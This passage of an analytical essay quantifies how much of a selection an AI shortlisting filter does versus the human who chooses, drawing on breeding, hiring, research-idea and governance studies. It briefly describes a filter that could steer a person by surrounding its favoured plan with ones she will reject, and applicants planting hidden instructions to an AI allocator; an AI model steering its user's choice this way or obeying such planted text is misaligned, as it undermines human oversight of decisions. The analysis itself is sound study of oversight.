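Plant breeders run into a milder version of this. *Modeling of genetic gain for single traits from marker-assisted seedling selection* (Ru, Hardner and colleagues, 2016) simulates breeders who discard seedlings after a DNA test and later choose among the survivors by looking at the grown plants. In one simulated population, a quarter of the seedlings tied for the best test result, so keeping the top 5% by DNA gave no more improvement than keeping the top 25%, even though the stricter cut counts as 2.3 more bits of selection.

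### Counting how good the result is

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, also counts in bits, but he starts from the outcome. He defines optimization power as the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, by the optimizer's own preferences. A one-in-a-thousand plan scores about 10 bits, regardless of how many plans were discarded to find it. A commenter under the post distinguishes power, which shows in the result, from effort, which depends on how the search works. The number of discarded plans is closer to effort.

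This handles the lottery correctly. A random plan averages 1.4 bits by luck, and drawing the shortlist by lottery doesn't change that average. If the official then picks the best of the ten shortlisted plans without error, the average rises to 4.2 bits, and the whole increase comes from her choice.

But ranks don't measure the size of an improvement. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky's measure gives both cases the same score. The post also considers a measure based on expected value above the worst outcome, but adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening changes the score. The post doesn't find a measure that meets all its requirements.

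The flood plans are an easier case because the calculations so far put their values on a single scale. Selection gain is the rise in the expected true value of the chosen plan. It is zero for a lottery, and it also reflects how much better a plan is.

### Selection gain in two stages

Suppose the plans' true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The filter scores each plan, and the scores have a correlation of r with the true values. The official receives the ten highest-scoring plans and picks one.

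The top 10 of 10,000 scores average 3.35 standard deviations above the mean. True value rises by only r for each unit of score, so the filter's gain is

3.35 × r

The official gets the best of ten plans, which would be worth 1.54 standard deviations if the ten were a random draw. But the filter has made them more alike. Their scores are all extreme, so they vary little in the part of their value that the score captures. The spread that remains is about √(1 − 0.93r²), and an official who makes no mistakes gains

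1.54 × √(1 − 0.93r²)

At r = 0.7 the filter adds 2.3 standard deviations and she adds 1.1, but at r = 0.3 she adds more than the filter, 1.5 compared with 1.0.

Suppose instead that the official makes mistakes, so her impression of each plan is its true value plus a random error unrelated to the filter's errors. The table uses two sizes of error, at which she would pick the better of two random plans from the full set 75% or 60% of the time.

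| Filter's correlation (r) | Filter's gain | Human's gain, no errors | Human's gain, accuracy 0.75 | Human's gain, accuracy 0.6 | Filter's share of the total, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 41%, 50%, 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 55%, 65%, 82% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 67%, 78%, 90% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 79%, 90%, 96% |

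The filter removes 10 bits in every row, but its share of the selection ranges from 0 to 96%. Its share passes half when r is about 0.42 if the official is perfect, 0.3 if her accuracy is 0.75, and 0.14 if it is 0.6, so even a crude filter makes most of the selection when the official is tired.

A better filter also makes her job harder, because the plans that reach her are closer in quality. If she picks the better plan in 75% of random pairs, she picks it in about 70% of pairs from the shortlist when r is 0.7, and 65% when r is 0.9.

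The length of the shortlist also matters. Picking from ten plans takes only nine of the official's 100 comparisons. If the filter with r = 0.7 passed her 101 plans instead and she compared them perfectly, she would end up at about 3.75 standard deviations rather than 3.5, and the credit would split evenly between her and the filter. At an accuracy of 0.75, the longer list makes almost no difference. At 0.6, it lowers the result from 2.6 to 2.3, because the extra plans are worse on average and she can't reliably avoid them.

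Breeders have long made calculations like these. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* still computes the gain from several rounds of selection with a formula it credits to Cochran and describes as well known. Ru and colleagues add the gain from the DNA test to the gain from the later choice, calculating the later gain from the variation that remains after the test. According to *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs*, most plant breeding programmes test many candidates imprecisely, then fewer more precisely. In its simulations of livestock breeding, the accuracy of the genetic test strongly affected the extra gain.

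### When a high correlation is misleading

The formula for the filter's gain assumes that the score predicts true value as well among excellent plans as among poor ones. A filter that can tell only whether a plan is above or below the median has a correlation of 0.8 with true value, so the formula gives it a gain of 2.7. But it can only draw ten plans at random from the better half, and those average 0.8. A perfect official who then picks the best of the ten adds 1.1, which is more than half of the total gain.

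Some real filters may be like this. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that conference reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones, and an AI that learned from such reviews could easily have the same weakness. Someone has to check a filter's accuracy among the top plans to know what it contributes to a shortlist of ten in 10,000, because a correlation measured over the whole set can greatly overstate that accuracy.

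### A hiring example

Real shortlists are often much less drastic. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied records of 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. The average job drew 233 applicants. About 36 passed the first screening, and about 7 passed the first interview.

Measured in bits, the screening accounted for slightly more of the selection than the interview did (2.7 against 2.4). To compare the standards used at the two stages, Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict the screening decisions and another to predict the hiring managers' decisions, both from applicants' CVs and the job descriptions. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43, and was higher in finance and engineering jobs and lower in legal and public relations jobs.

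If the manager's own judgment is the standard, she makes no errors by definition, and the two-stage calculation gives a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations from the screening and about 1.3 from the first interview. The manager therefore did about two-thirds of the selecting, even though the screening removed more candidates. The true figure for the screening is probably even lower, because a manager also learns things in an interview that aren't in the CV.

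### Which step to credit first

All these shares count the filter's contribution first, as the value of a random plan from the shortlist, and then count what the official's choice adds. The calculation could just as well start with the official. If a lottery replaced the filter, she would gain 1.5 by picking the best of ten random plans. A filter with r = 0.7 raises the total to 3.5, so its contribution falls from 2.3 to 1.9 and its share from 67% to 56%. At r = 0.9, its share falls from 79% to 60%.

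The order matters because the two steps partly do the same job. Once the filter has selected plans for quality, the official has less left to find. A common compromise is to average the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives the filter 62% at r = 0.7, but it splits the overlap by convention and doesn't show whether the filter or the official produced it.

The order can change whether the filter's credit is positive or negative. Suppose a shortlist has one plan 4 standard deviations above the mean and nine plans 1 below it, so the ten average −0.5. Crediting the filter first gives it −0.5, as if it had done harm, and gives the official 4.5. Crediting her first gives her 1.5 and the filter 2.5.

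The second answer seems fairer here, because a shortlist needs only one great plan if someone can recognise it. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) starts from a similar case. In the online game EteRNA, thousands of players propose designs for RNA molecules, but a laboratory can make only a few of them. Making them shows which is best, so the earlier vote mainly needs to put at least one great design on the list.

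A shortlist of k options is most likely to contain the best one if it consists of the k options with the highest individual chances of being best. These aren't always the top k of the most probable ranking, because an option can do badly in that ranking but come first in many others that are each a little less probable.

### What the city would lose without each step

Another way to assign credit is to remove a step and see how much worse the result gets, which depends on what replaces that step. Without the official, the city would build the AI's top plan, worth 2.7 standard deviations at r = 0.7, rather than pick at random from the shortlist. Without the filter, the official could use her 100 comparisons on 101 random plans.

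| Official's accuracy | Filter and official | AI's top plan | Official alone, 101 random plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

With a perfect official, removing her reduces the gain by 0.8 and removing the filter reduces it by 1.0, a nearly even split. These two losses add up to only half of the total gain, because either party could have achieved much of the rest alone. When her accuracy is 0.75, removing the filter reduces the gain by four times as much as removing her does.

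At 0.6, the city would do slightly better without her. She still improves on a random plan from the shortlist, so her gain in the two-stage sum is 0.3. But she ignores the AI's ranking of the ten plans, which is better evidence than her own impressions. She could avoid the loss by weighing the ranking and her impressions together, as breeders combine a DNA score and a field score in one index.

A filter can also do harm. If r is below about 0.3, a perfect official does better with 101 random plans than with the filter's ten. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023) proves something similar for hiring, in a model where candidates decide whether to apply. An automatic pre-screen improves the final decisions if it is accurate enough, but under some conditions a poor one makes them worse.

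The official may also have a better replacement for the AI's filter than a random draw. In the five-feature example, a model fitted to 100 of her own comparisons at an accuracy of 0.75 reached about 3.7 standard deviations, more than the 3.0 she gets here with the filter. If she could use such a model, she would lose nothing by giving up the filter.

### When the filter and the human judge alike

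The calculations also assume that the filter and the official make unrelated mistakes. If the filter instead copied her impressions perfectly, errors included, its top plan would always be her favourite, and her choice would add nothing. At an accuracy of 0.75, the result would then be 2.7 standard deviations instead of 3.0.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove a general version of this result. Their model gives each applicant a true quality, a screening score and a manager's score, all on bell curves. If the accuracy of both scores stays fixed, the average quality of the people hired falls as the scores become more alike, within the range of correlations their proof covers, because the manager's score repeats more of the information in the screening score. They say a firm choosing between two equally accurate screening programs should therefore take the one that agrees less with its managers.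 Training a screening program on managers' past evaluations makes it agree with them more.

How closely the AI's scores match the manager's also affects whether changing the shortlist changes who gets hired. Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated shortlists with equal numbers of men and women, for jobs where 31% of applicants were women on average. Women made up only 41% of the candidates the simulated manager then favoured. If the two sets of scores had matched perfectly, equalizing the shortlist would not have changed the final mix.

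### When two rankings beat one

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, by Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, gives the fullest theory of selection in which an AI makes a shortlist and a human chooses from it. It analyzes when the two together find the best option more often than either would alone, a result researchers call complementarity.

An algorithm ranks n items with some errors and passes its top k to a human, who picks the one she ranks highest in her own imperfect ranking. The algorithm decides alone if k is 1, and the human does if k is n. Both rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a factor of e^φ for every pair it puts in the wrong order, so a higher φ means a more accurate judge.

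Donahue and colleagues prove that a shortlist of two always helps when both parties are equally accurate and rank independently. With three items and φ = 1, each party finds the best item 66.5% of the time alone, compared with 69.3% when they work together.

The proof pairs rescues, where the human corrects the algorithm's wrong first choice, with spoilers, where she replaces a correct first choice with a wrong one. Suppose A is the best item, the algorithm ranks the items C, A, B, and the human ranks them B, A, C. The shortlist is the algorithm's top two, C and A, and she picks A, which is a rescue. Swapping A and C in both rankings gives A, C, B for the algorithm and B, C, A for the human, so she picks C from the same shortlist, which is a spoiler.

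Every rescue has exactly one such partner, so there are as many spoilers as rescues. The human and the algorithm therefore gain from working together only if the rescues are more probable. With a shortlist of two, the swap from rescue to spoiler puts one pair of options in the right order in the algorithm's ranking and at least one pair in the wrong order in the human's. So if the two are equally accurate, a spoiler is never more probable than its partner and is sometimes less probable.

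When the AI and the human differ in accuracy, it matters which is more accurate. The table shows results for three items and a shortlist of two, with φ = 1 for the less accurate party and φ = 1.3 for the more accurate one.

| Who is more accurate | The more accurate party alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both at 1) | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Human | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Algorithm | 74.2% | 71.4% |

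A good human loses nothing by letting a weaker algorithm drop one item, but a good algorithm does worse when a weaker human makes the final pick. Donahue and colleagues show that for three items, a more accurate human can always gain from a somewhat less accurate algorithm. When the algorithm is more accurate, the benefit is guaranteed only if it is up to 1% more accurate than the human. They explain that an accurate algorithm nearly always shortlists the best item, so improving it further helps little, while improving the human directly improves the final pick.

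This seems to favour the human's side of step 6, but it depends on the set being small. Dropping one item of three is much easier than cutting 10,000 plans to ten. In the flood model, a filter with a correlation of 0.9 and an official with 0.7 average about 3.35 standard deviations. Swapping the two correlations lowers the average only to about 3.3, so the asymmetry almost disappears.

Donahue and colleagues found the same patterns in simulations where each party sees every item's value with some random error, including some with ten items. All their results concern finding the best item, so choosing the second-best item counts the same as choosing the worst.

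### Anchoring on the AI's order

The benefit disappears if the human starts from the algorithm's ranking instead of her own. Donahue and colleagues model this *anchoring* with a weight from 0, where her ranking scatters around the true order, to 1, where it scatters around the order the algorithm showed her.

At full anchoring, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either party is and however long the shortlist. In the three-item example with φ = 1 for both, the pair's success rate falls from 69.3% to 55%, while the algorithm alone succeeds 66.5% of the time. The human no longer adds any information of her own and only introduces errors into the algorithm's ranking, which can move its first choice down.

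Full anchoring is therefore worse than simple deference, since a person who just took the AI's top item would match its 66.5%. In simulations with five items, the person and the AI together could still do better than either alone when the anchoring weight or the shortlist was small. With stronger anchoring, the best shortlist may be a single item, which leaves the decision to the AI.

An AI that shows its ten flood plans in random order, without scores, gives the official no ranking to anchor on. But Donahue and colleagues note that the human's and the AI's rankings can also be alike because both rely on the same information. If the official and the filter both work from the AI's summaries, shuffling the list won't make their errors independent. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real recommendations influence people.

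### Filters that rank differently from the user

Song and colleagues, whose work on misaligned filters is the source of the example about Alice's three routes, extend the equal-accuracy result. They prove that a shortlist of any size between one item and the full set improves on the human choosing alone, as long as the algorithm is as accurate as she is and agrees with her true order for every item that has any value to her. They call this improvement uplift, a weaker standard than complementarity because the pair doesn't have to beat the algorithm alone.

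They also work out the best filter for someone who cares only about getting her favourite. It puts the favourite first and then ranks the rest from worst to second best. With three items and φ = 1, a human picks the best item 73% of the time when she sees it alongside the second best, and 84% of the time when she sees it alongside the worst.

That advice doesn't apply to every set of plans. Song and colleagues find that the reversal helps when one option is far more valuable than the ones it reorders and the human is reasonably accurate. If the reordered options are nearly as good as the best, or the human's comparisons are very noisy, she does better with a filter that shares her order. For flood plans whose values follow a bell curve, where the second-best plan is almost as good as the best, adding bad plans to the list would mostly give a tired official more chances to pick a bad one.

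Where the reversal does help, it is hard to say whether the human or the AI made the selection. The human chooses freely, and more reliably than before, because the filter decided which plans to put beside her favourite. A filter that favoured a different plan could use the same method, leaving out the plan she would have preferred and surrounding its own with plans she is sure to reject.

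## What happens where AI shortlists and people choose

The two-stage calculation depends on how accurate the filter and the person each are, and the flood example assumed both figures. Several recent studies have measured at least one of them. Many of these studies use research ideas, because experts can judge an idea on paper and someone can then test whether it works.

### Research ideas ranked by an AI and by a person

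In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) set up nearly the same situation as the six steps describe. They had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy.

Most of the ideas were repeats. After software removed any idea too similar to an earlier one, about 200 remained on each topic, or some 1,400 in all, a twentieth of the original number. Removing the repeats counts as 4.3 bits of selection, but it does not favour good ideas over bad ones.

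The same model then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, matching ideas with similar win-loss records. That takes about 3,500 comparisons, far more than anyone could reasonably make. About one idea in 32 wins all five rounds, or roughly six per topic. The study used 49 of the top-ranked ideas.

One of the researchers also ranked the AI's ideas by hand and picked 49. The researcher's list and the AI's list had 17 ideas in common, compared with about two expected by chance. So their standards overlapped somewhat, but about two-thirds of their picks differed.

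Next, 79 experts reviewed both lists, along with 49 ideas written by other experts, without knowing where any idea came from. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. On a ten-point scale, the expert-written ideas averaged 4.68 overall, the AI's picks 4.85 and the person's picks 5.34.

The 17 shared ideas count equally in both AI lists, so the whole difference comes from the other 32. Those must have scored about three-quarters of a point higher on the person's list. The gap is only suggestive, because it is a little under two standard errors if we treat the lists as separate samples, and it reflects one person's judgment.

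Even so, the researcher seems to have filtered the ideas better than 3,500 AI comparisons did, which is some evidence against step 5. Reading all 1,400 ideas at the reviewers' pace would have taken about 750 hours, so the researcher almost certainly skimmed them. This was possible only because software had already removed the repeats, and 10,000 distinct plans would be much harder to skim.

In a trial on conference papers rewritten as proposals, the AI picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. If scores and quality follow bell curves, that implies a correlation between them of a little under 0.5. In the flood example, a filter that accurate would do slightly more than half of the selecting, even if the official made no mistakes.

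The ranker did much worse on the ideas themselves. Si and colleagues tested whether it could place ideas that reviewers had scored in the top and bottom quarters in the correct half. It was right 53.3% of the time, which implies a correlation with the reviewers' scores below 0.1. A filter that weak would contribute less than even a tired official. But the percentages suggest a test on only about 60 ideas, where 53.3% is two more correct answers than expected from guessing, so the true correlation could easily be several times higher.

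The reviewers hardly agreed with each other either. When half of them ranked the ideas and the other half served as the check, the two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviews of finished conference papers on language models. The ranker may have done poorly partly because there was no stable verdict for it to match.

We still can't say how much better either ranking was than choosing at random, because nobody reviewed a random sample of the 1,400. A few dozen extra reviews would have provided that figure.

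### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had produced the ideas.

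| Source of the idea | Projects | Overall score as an idea | Overall score as a finished project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 24 | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Experts | 19 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and finished slightly behind, though the final difference is too small to be reliable when each project is counted as one average score.

On most measures, an idea's scores before the work was done were only weakly related to its scores afterwards, and this result matters more for how selection is divided between AI and people. Among the AI ideas, those that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to be less exciting as finished projects. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that majorities of experts did no better than guessing.

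Si and colleagues traced much of the drop to reviewers seeing the results. Reviewers of a written idea often assumed that the method would work. When they could see the results, they noticed that it barely beat a simple alternative, that it cost too much to run, or that the experiment left out an obvious comparison. A smaller cause was that six AI ideas originally included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

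If the best ideas are the ones that turn out best when tried, the AI's ranking and the reviewers' scores may both have done little to select them. If so, it hardly matters whether the filter accounts for 10% or 90% of the selection. The evidence for this is limited to 43 projects, all about ways of prompting language models. Getting better evidence would take a lot of work, since carrying out all 1,400 ideas at 103 hours each would take one person about 72 years.

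### AI judges and human panels

A filter can also fail by ranking options differently from how its user would. In a study of one-page research proposals that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, four AI models and a human panel scored and ranked the same 70 proposals. The proposals answered 20 research questions, about 3.5 per question, so a judge choosing at random would pick the panel's favourite for a given question roughly 30% of the time.

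| Judge | Picks the panel's favourite | Orders a pair as the panel does |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 70% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30% | 59.8% |

The overlap between each reviewer and the panel probably inflates the human figures, so GPT-4.1 may be about as good as a single reviewer at ordering pairs. None of the four models was a leading one by the time the study came out, and stronger models may do better.

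How close a model's scores were to the panel's was a poor guide to whether it would make a good filter. Qwen's scores differed from the panel's by an average of 0.58 points on a five-point scale, almost the same as an individual person's (0.57), but its rankings had almost no relation to the panel's. A judge can get close to the average by giving nearly everything a middling score, but such scores are useless for making a shortlist.

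GPT-4.1 also favoured proposals that teams had written with AI help, giving them an overall score 0.18 points higher than the others. The human panel's difference was only 0.04. A filter that kept every proposal GPT-4.1 scored 4 or above would have kept 34 of the 36 AI-assisted proposals and 26 of the other 34. The same cut-off applied to the panel's average scores would have kept 10 AI-assisted proposals and 7 others.

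This suggests that the filter's preferences differ from the panel's, but the evidence is weak. The difference between GPT-4.1's preference and the panel's was not statistically significant. Teams with and without AI help had also worked on the same question in only one case out of 20, so some of GPT-4.1's preference may have been for the questions.

*Reach Into The CHOIR*, the study in which two groups of models ranked candidate answers, included a small check with people. One group had taken on invented personalities and the other had not. For each of 12 questions, 25 people chose an answer. Of these 300 choices, 37.3% matched the top answer of the group with personalities and 28.3% matched that of the group without.

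If the AI had shown only its top-ranked answer, people would have lost the answer they wanted in about two-thirds of cases. How well the models did depends on how many answers people could choose from, since a random pick would match a person's choice 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. Both groups of models also tended to shortlist answers that other models had written under invented personalities, but people chose those answers about as often as chance would predict.

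### A filter that loses most of what matters

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) gives the clearest example of a bad cut. In the study, an AI wrote checklists for due diligence, the investigation a company makes before it buys another business or signs a large contract. The AI wrote between 336 and 478 possible checks in each of four test cases. Senior practitioners had listed 58 to 73 checks for each case, and the AI's pool covered 87.6% of them.

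The AI then had to cut the pool to a usable length without seeing the practitioners' lists. For comparison, the researchers also ordered the checks using those lists, adding at each step the check that covered the most material not already covered. Nobody could use this ordering in practice, but it shows roughly how good a cut was possible.

| Checks kept | Covered by the AI's own ranking | Covered by the ordering that used the experts' list |
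|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 45% |
| 30 | 24% | 82% |
| 60 | 35% | 88% |
| 200 | 72% | 88% |

Both methods narrow about 390 checks to 30, which is 3.7 bits of selection, but one keeps most of the checks the practitioners wanted while the other loses three-quarters of them. A lawyer who received the worse list could judge every item on it perfectly and still not recover the missing checks unless she thought of them herself.

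The ranking failed partly because it scored each check by how closely it resembled its five nearest neighbours in the pool, on the theory that the AI would repeat important points. Repeated points did rise to the top, but their near-copies rose with them and took up places on the list. Asking a language model to prune the pool instead worked worse than leaving the pool alone, because the model threw out useful but unusual checks.

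An official choosing one flood plan doesn't need 30 plans that complement one another, so this fault would affect her less. But 20 versions of the same plan would leave her almost no choice. An AI program also decided which checks in this study matched the practitioners' lists, and no person verified its decisions, but the gap at 30 items is so large that moderate matching errors wouldn't close it.

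Karkehabadi and colleagues also found that writing more checks in the same way improved coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points across all their attempts combined. A new way of searching the documents, such as going through each contract clause in turn, added between 6 and 10 points. Like the 200 distinct ideas among 4,000, this suggests that the number of drafts is a poor measure of how much choice a person has.

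### Advice that changes the person's choice

An AI can influence a selection without removing any options. Lane and co-authors tested this with MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In its 2024 health contest, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers decided which of 48 entries should pass the first round. Some worked without AI help, while others saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a written reason.

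Screeners who saw the AI's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Adding written reasons to the recommendations made no difference on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, where the AI could not cite a fact, people followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave a reason. The AI influenced experts as much as non-experts.

The AI changed which entries went through here, even though every entry reached a person and so, measured in bits, the AI did no selecting. The flood calculations count all selection after the shortlist as the official's, so they understate the AI's influence whenever she also sees its opinion.

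*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reports later results from Lane's team. AI recommendations given without reasons improved decisions compared with people working alone, but the same recommendations given with reasons did not. People who read the reasons spent less effort on the entries. They were also less likely to overrule the AI when they should have, especially on borderline entries.

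The result from Lane's team is compatible with the model by Donahue and colleagues, in which a person who starts from the algorithm's ranking does worse than the algorithm alone. Lane's team compared assisted people with unassisted people, and assisted people can do better than unassisted people but still worse than the algorithm alone.

In the original experiment, mouse tracking showed that screeners who clicked around more after the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it. Looking harder may have helped them find mistakes, or they may have looked harder because they already disagreed.

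De Freitas and colleagues suggest withholding written reasons during screening. They also suggest putting every idea into the same format first, because people tend to mistake AI systems' fluent prose for quality. Si and colleagues had done this in their study of research ideas, using a language model to rewrite every proposal in one style before review.

Their framework also covers a filter built mostly from human judgment. A 2025 study by Kireyev and co-authors examined 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 submissions, or about 480 per contest. The team combined past expert scores with a language model's ratings to predict which submissions a sponsor would want. A reviewer working down the resulting ranking would find every finalist after reading 28.4% fewer submissions than with a ranking by the experts' average score.

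Most of that improvement came from giving different weights to the experts' scores, and the language model's ratings added less. Software produced the ranking and would get the credit under step 6, even though people supplied most of the information in it.

### Separating a person's taste from the ranking

None of these studies has everything the two-stage calculation needs.

| Study | Options | Left after the AI's cut | People judging | Still needed to divide the selection |
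|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | about 1,400 | 49 | 79 reviewers and one ranker | Scores for a random sample of the 1,400 |
| Chen and colleagues | 70 | 70 | A panel | A person choosing from an AI's shortlist |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues | 336 to 478 per case | 30 | None | A person choosing from the 30 |
| Lane | 48 | 48 | 228 screeners | A cut made by the AI |

Hiring and shopping sites seem like a better source because they constantly record what people choose from ranked lists, but those choices are hard to interpret. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on AI in recruitment, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that clicks and applications reflect several influences at once. Someone may apply for a job because they want it, because they are qualified for it, or because the site put it at the top of the page.

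Suppose the official picks the first plan on her shortlist 60% of the time. Her record of choices looks the same whether the AI is good at putting her favourite first or she tends to take whatever comes first. If the city trained the next filter on that record, it would be treating any influence the old filter had on her choices as her taste.

Shuffling the shortlist would show whether she picks the same plan wherever it appears, which would make the choice hers, or keeps picking whichever plan is listed first, which would mean the ranking determines her choice. Shuffling can't show what she would have picked from the plans the filter discarded, because she never saw them.

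### Where a test makes the last cut

The limit on human comparisons stops mattering when a quick, reliable test can score the options, as a proof-checking program can for mathematical proofs. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but only once, however many proofs the AI attempts.

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose computer programs for scientific tasks, such as finding genes whose activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. Each task had an evaluator that ran and scored the programs, so ranking the 1,600 proposals from a full search required no human judgment. On the gene task, the best program scored 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best existing method.

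The researchers used a filter anyway because running every program takes time. They trained it on 40,733 proposals with known scores, then tested it on 5,783 others from the same tasks. When it discarded half of them, it kept 82% of the proposals that scored in the top 5%. Random selection would have kept 50%. Language models that simply read and judged the proposals did worse than the trained filter.

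If both scores follow bell curves, that result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the filter's score and the real score. Such a filter is fairly safe when it removes half of the options. If it had kept only the top 1%, it would have kept only about 5% of the best proposals. The official's filter keeps an even smaller share, 20 of 10,000 flood plans, or 0.2%.

Xu and colleagues had a large advantage over the city because they could train their filter on tens of thousands of known results. The city has no such results for its flood plans. It will build only one of them, and it may wait decades for a flood that tests it.

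Laboratory tests fall in between. They can determine which molecule works without relying on anyone's opinion, but a single experiment may take months. A laboratory that can run 50 a year faces the same problem as the official, with a limit on experiments instead of comparisons. Each experiment is far more reliable than a ten-minute reading and can show that a favoured candidate doesn't work, but experiments provide no evidence about the thousands of candidates that a filter removed before testing.

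## Whether the larger share of selection lets the AI set the aim, and how a person can check it

Even if the AI does 90% of the selecting among the flood plans, by whichever measure, the official still directs the result if the filter selects for what she wants. So whether the AI directs the result depends on the filter's criterion, which she can check with some of her 100 comparisons.

### A sorting program sets no aim

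A spreadsheet can sort 10,000 plans by cost in a moment, supplying the 118,000 bits of a complete ranking. The official supplies one bit when she chooses whether the cheapest or the most expensive plans come first, but changing that bit reverses the entire list. The spreadsheet therefore doesn't set the city's priorities, even though it supplies nearly all the bits.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, based a proposal on this division of labour in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, a 2025 essay on his own site. He would let AIs do most of the work and have people supply a small amount of careful judgment, because people don't have enough attention for every decision a large group faces.

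*Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation staff member, gives the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. Competing AI models grade the rest, and her 100 grades determine which models to rely on. If the grades are pass or fail, and one model agrees with her 80% of the time and another 65%, her grades on 100 randomly chosen assignments will identify the better model about 99% of the time. Her choice between the two models carries one bit of information, and it determines the other 900 grades.

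The proposal needs several competing models. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reports Buterin's warning that if a single AI allocates funding, applicants will fill their applications with hidden instructions to it. The people who write the options can therefore steer a filter away from its user's aim, even if its designers did their job properly.

The sorting example also makes the official's task look easier than it is. A plan's cost is printed on its first page, but ranking plans by "the best protection for the district" takes judgment. Her criterion only partly determines that ranking, because the AI has to decide questions she left open, such as how many years ahead to look and whether the old market is worth saving.

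### The power of whoever writes the menu

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a model from political economy of how someone can control a result while leaving the final choice to others. A body called the agenda setter proposes a public budget, which voters can accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The agenda setter wants to spend as much as possible.

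Suppose the official has the only vote and wants to spend $30 million on flood protection. She dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $10 million, saying no leaves her $20 million short of her ideal, so she will accept anything up to $50 million, and the setter proposes $50 million.

| Spending if she rejects the proposal | What the setter proposes | Distance from her ideal |
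|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 million | $30 million |
| $10 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| $25 million | $35 million | $5 million |
| $30 million | $30 million | none |

She would vote for a $30 million plan over any of these, but nobody proposes one. Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to "barriers to entry", which keep rival proposals off the ballot. The power grows as the fallback gets worse. They point out that, surprisingly, voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves them with no service at all.

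A longer menu doesn't necessarily help. With a $10 million fallback, the setter could offer ten plans costing between $49 million and $50 million. The official could compare them all and pick the cheapest, but that would lower the cost by at most $1 million.

The model assumes that the setter knows exactly what voters will accept and that voters get a single vote. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The official has more freedom than these voters, since she can send the list back and ask for cheaper plans. But she has to know that cheaper plans are possible, and she may feel unable to wait for them if the city has no flood defences and a wet winter is coming.

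### Ten good plans with the same flaw

Even a slight bias in a filter can determine what fills a shortlist. Suppose half of the 10,000 plans demolish the old market and half keep it, and the two groups are otherwise equally good. The filter measures quality perfectly but adds a bonus to the score of every plan that demolishes the market, perhaps because selling the land improves the city's accounts. It then shortlists the ten plans with the highest scores.

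| Bonus for demolishing the market, in standard deviations | Share of the shortlist that keeps the market | Chance that all ten plans demolish it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 15% | about 20% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.03% | over 99% |

The bonus has a larger effect when fewer plans pass the filter. If half of the plans passed the filter with a bonus of 1, 31% of those would keep the market. When only one plan in a thousand passes, almost none do, because only the very best market-keeping plans score high enough to pass.

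Suppose the official would, on reflection, judge a plan one standard deviation worse for losing the market. Every plan on her shortlist is excellent in other respects, and she can choose freely among them. The plan she picks will still be about one standard deviation worse than the best plan that keeps the market, however carefully she chooses among the ten.

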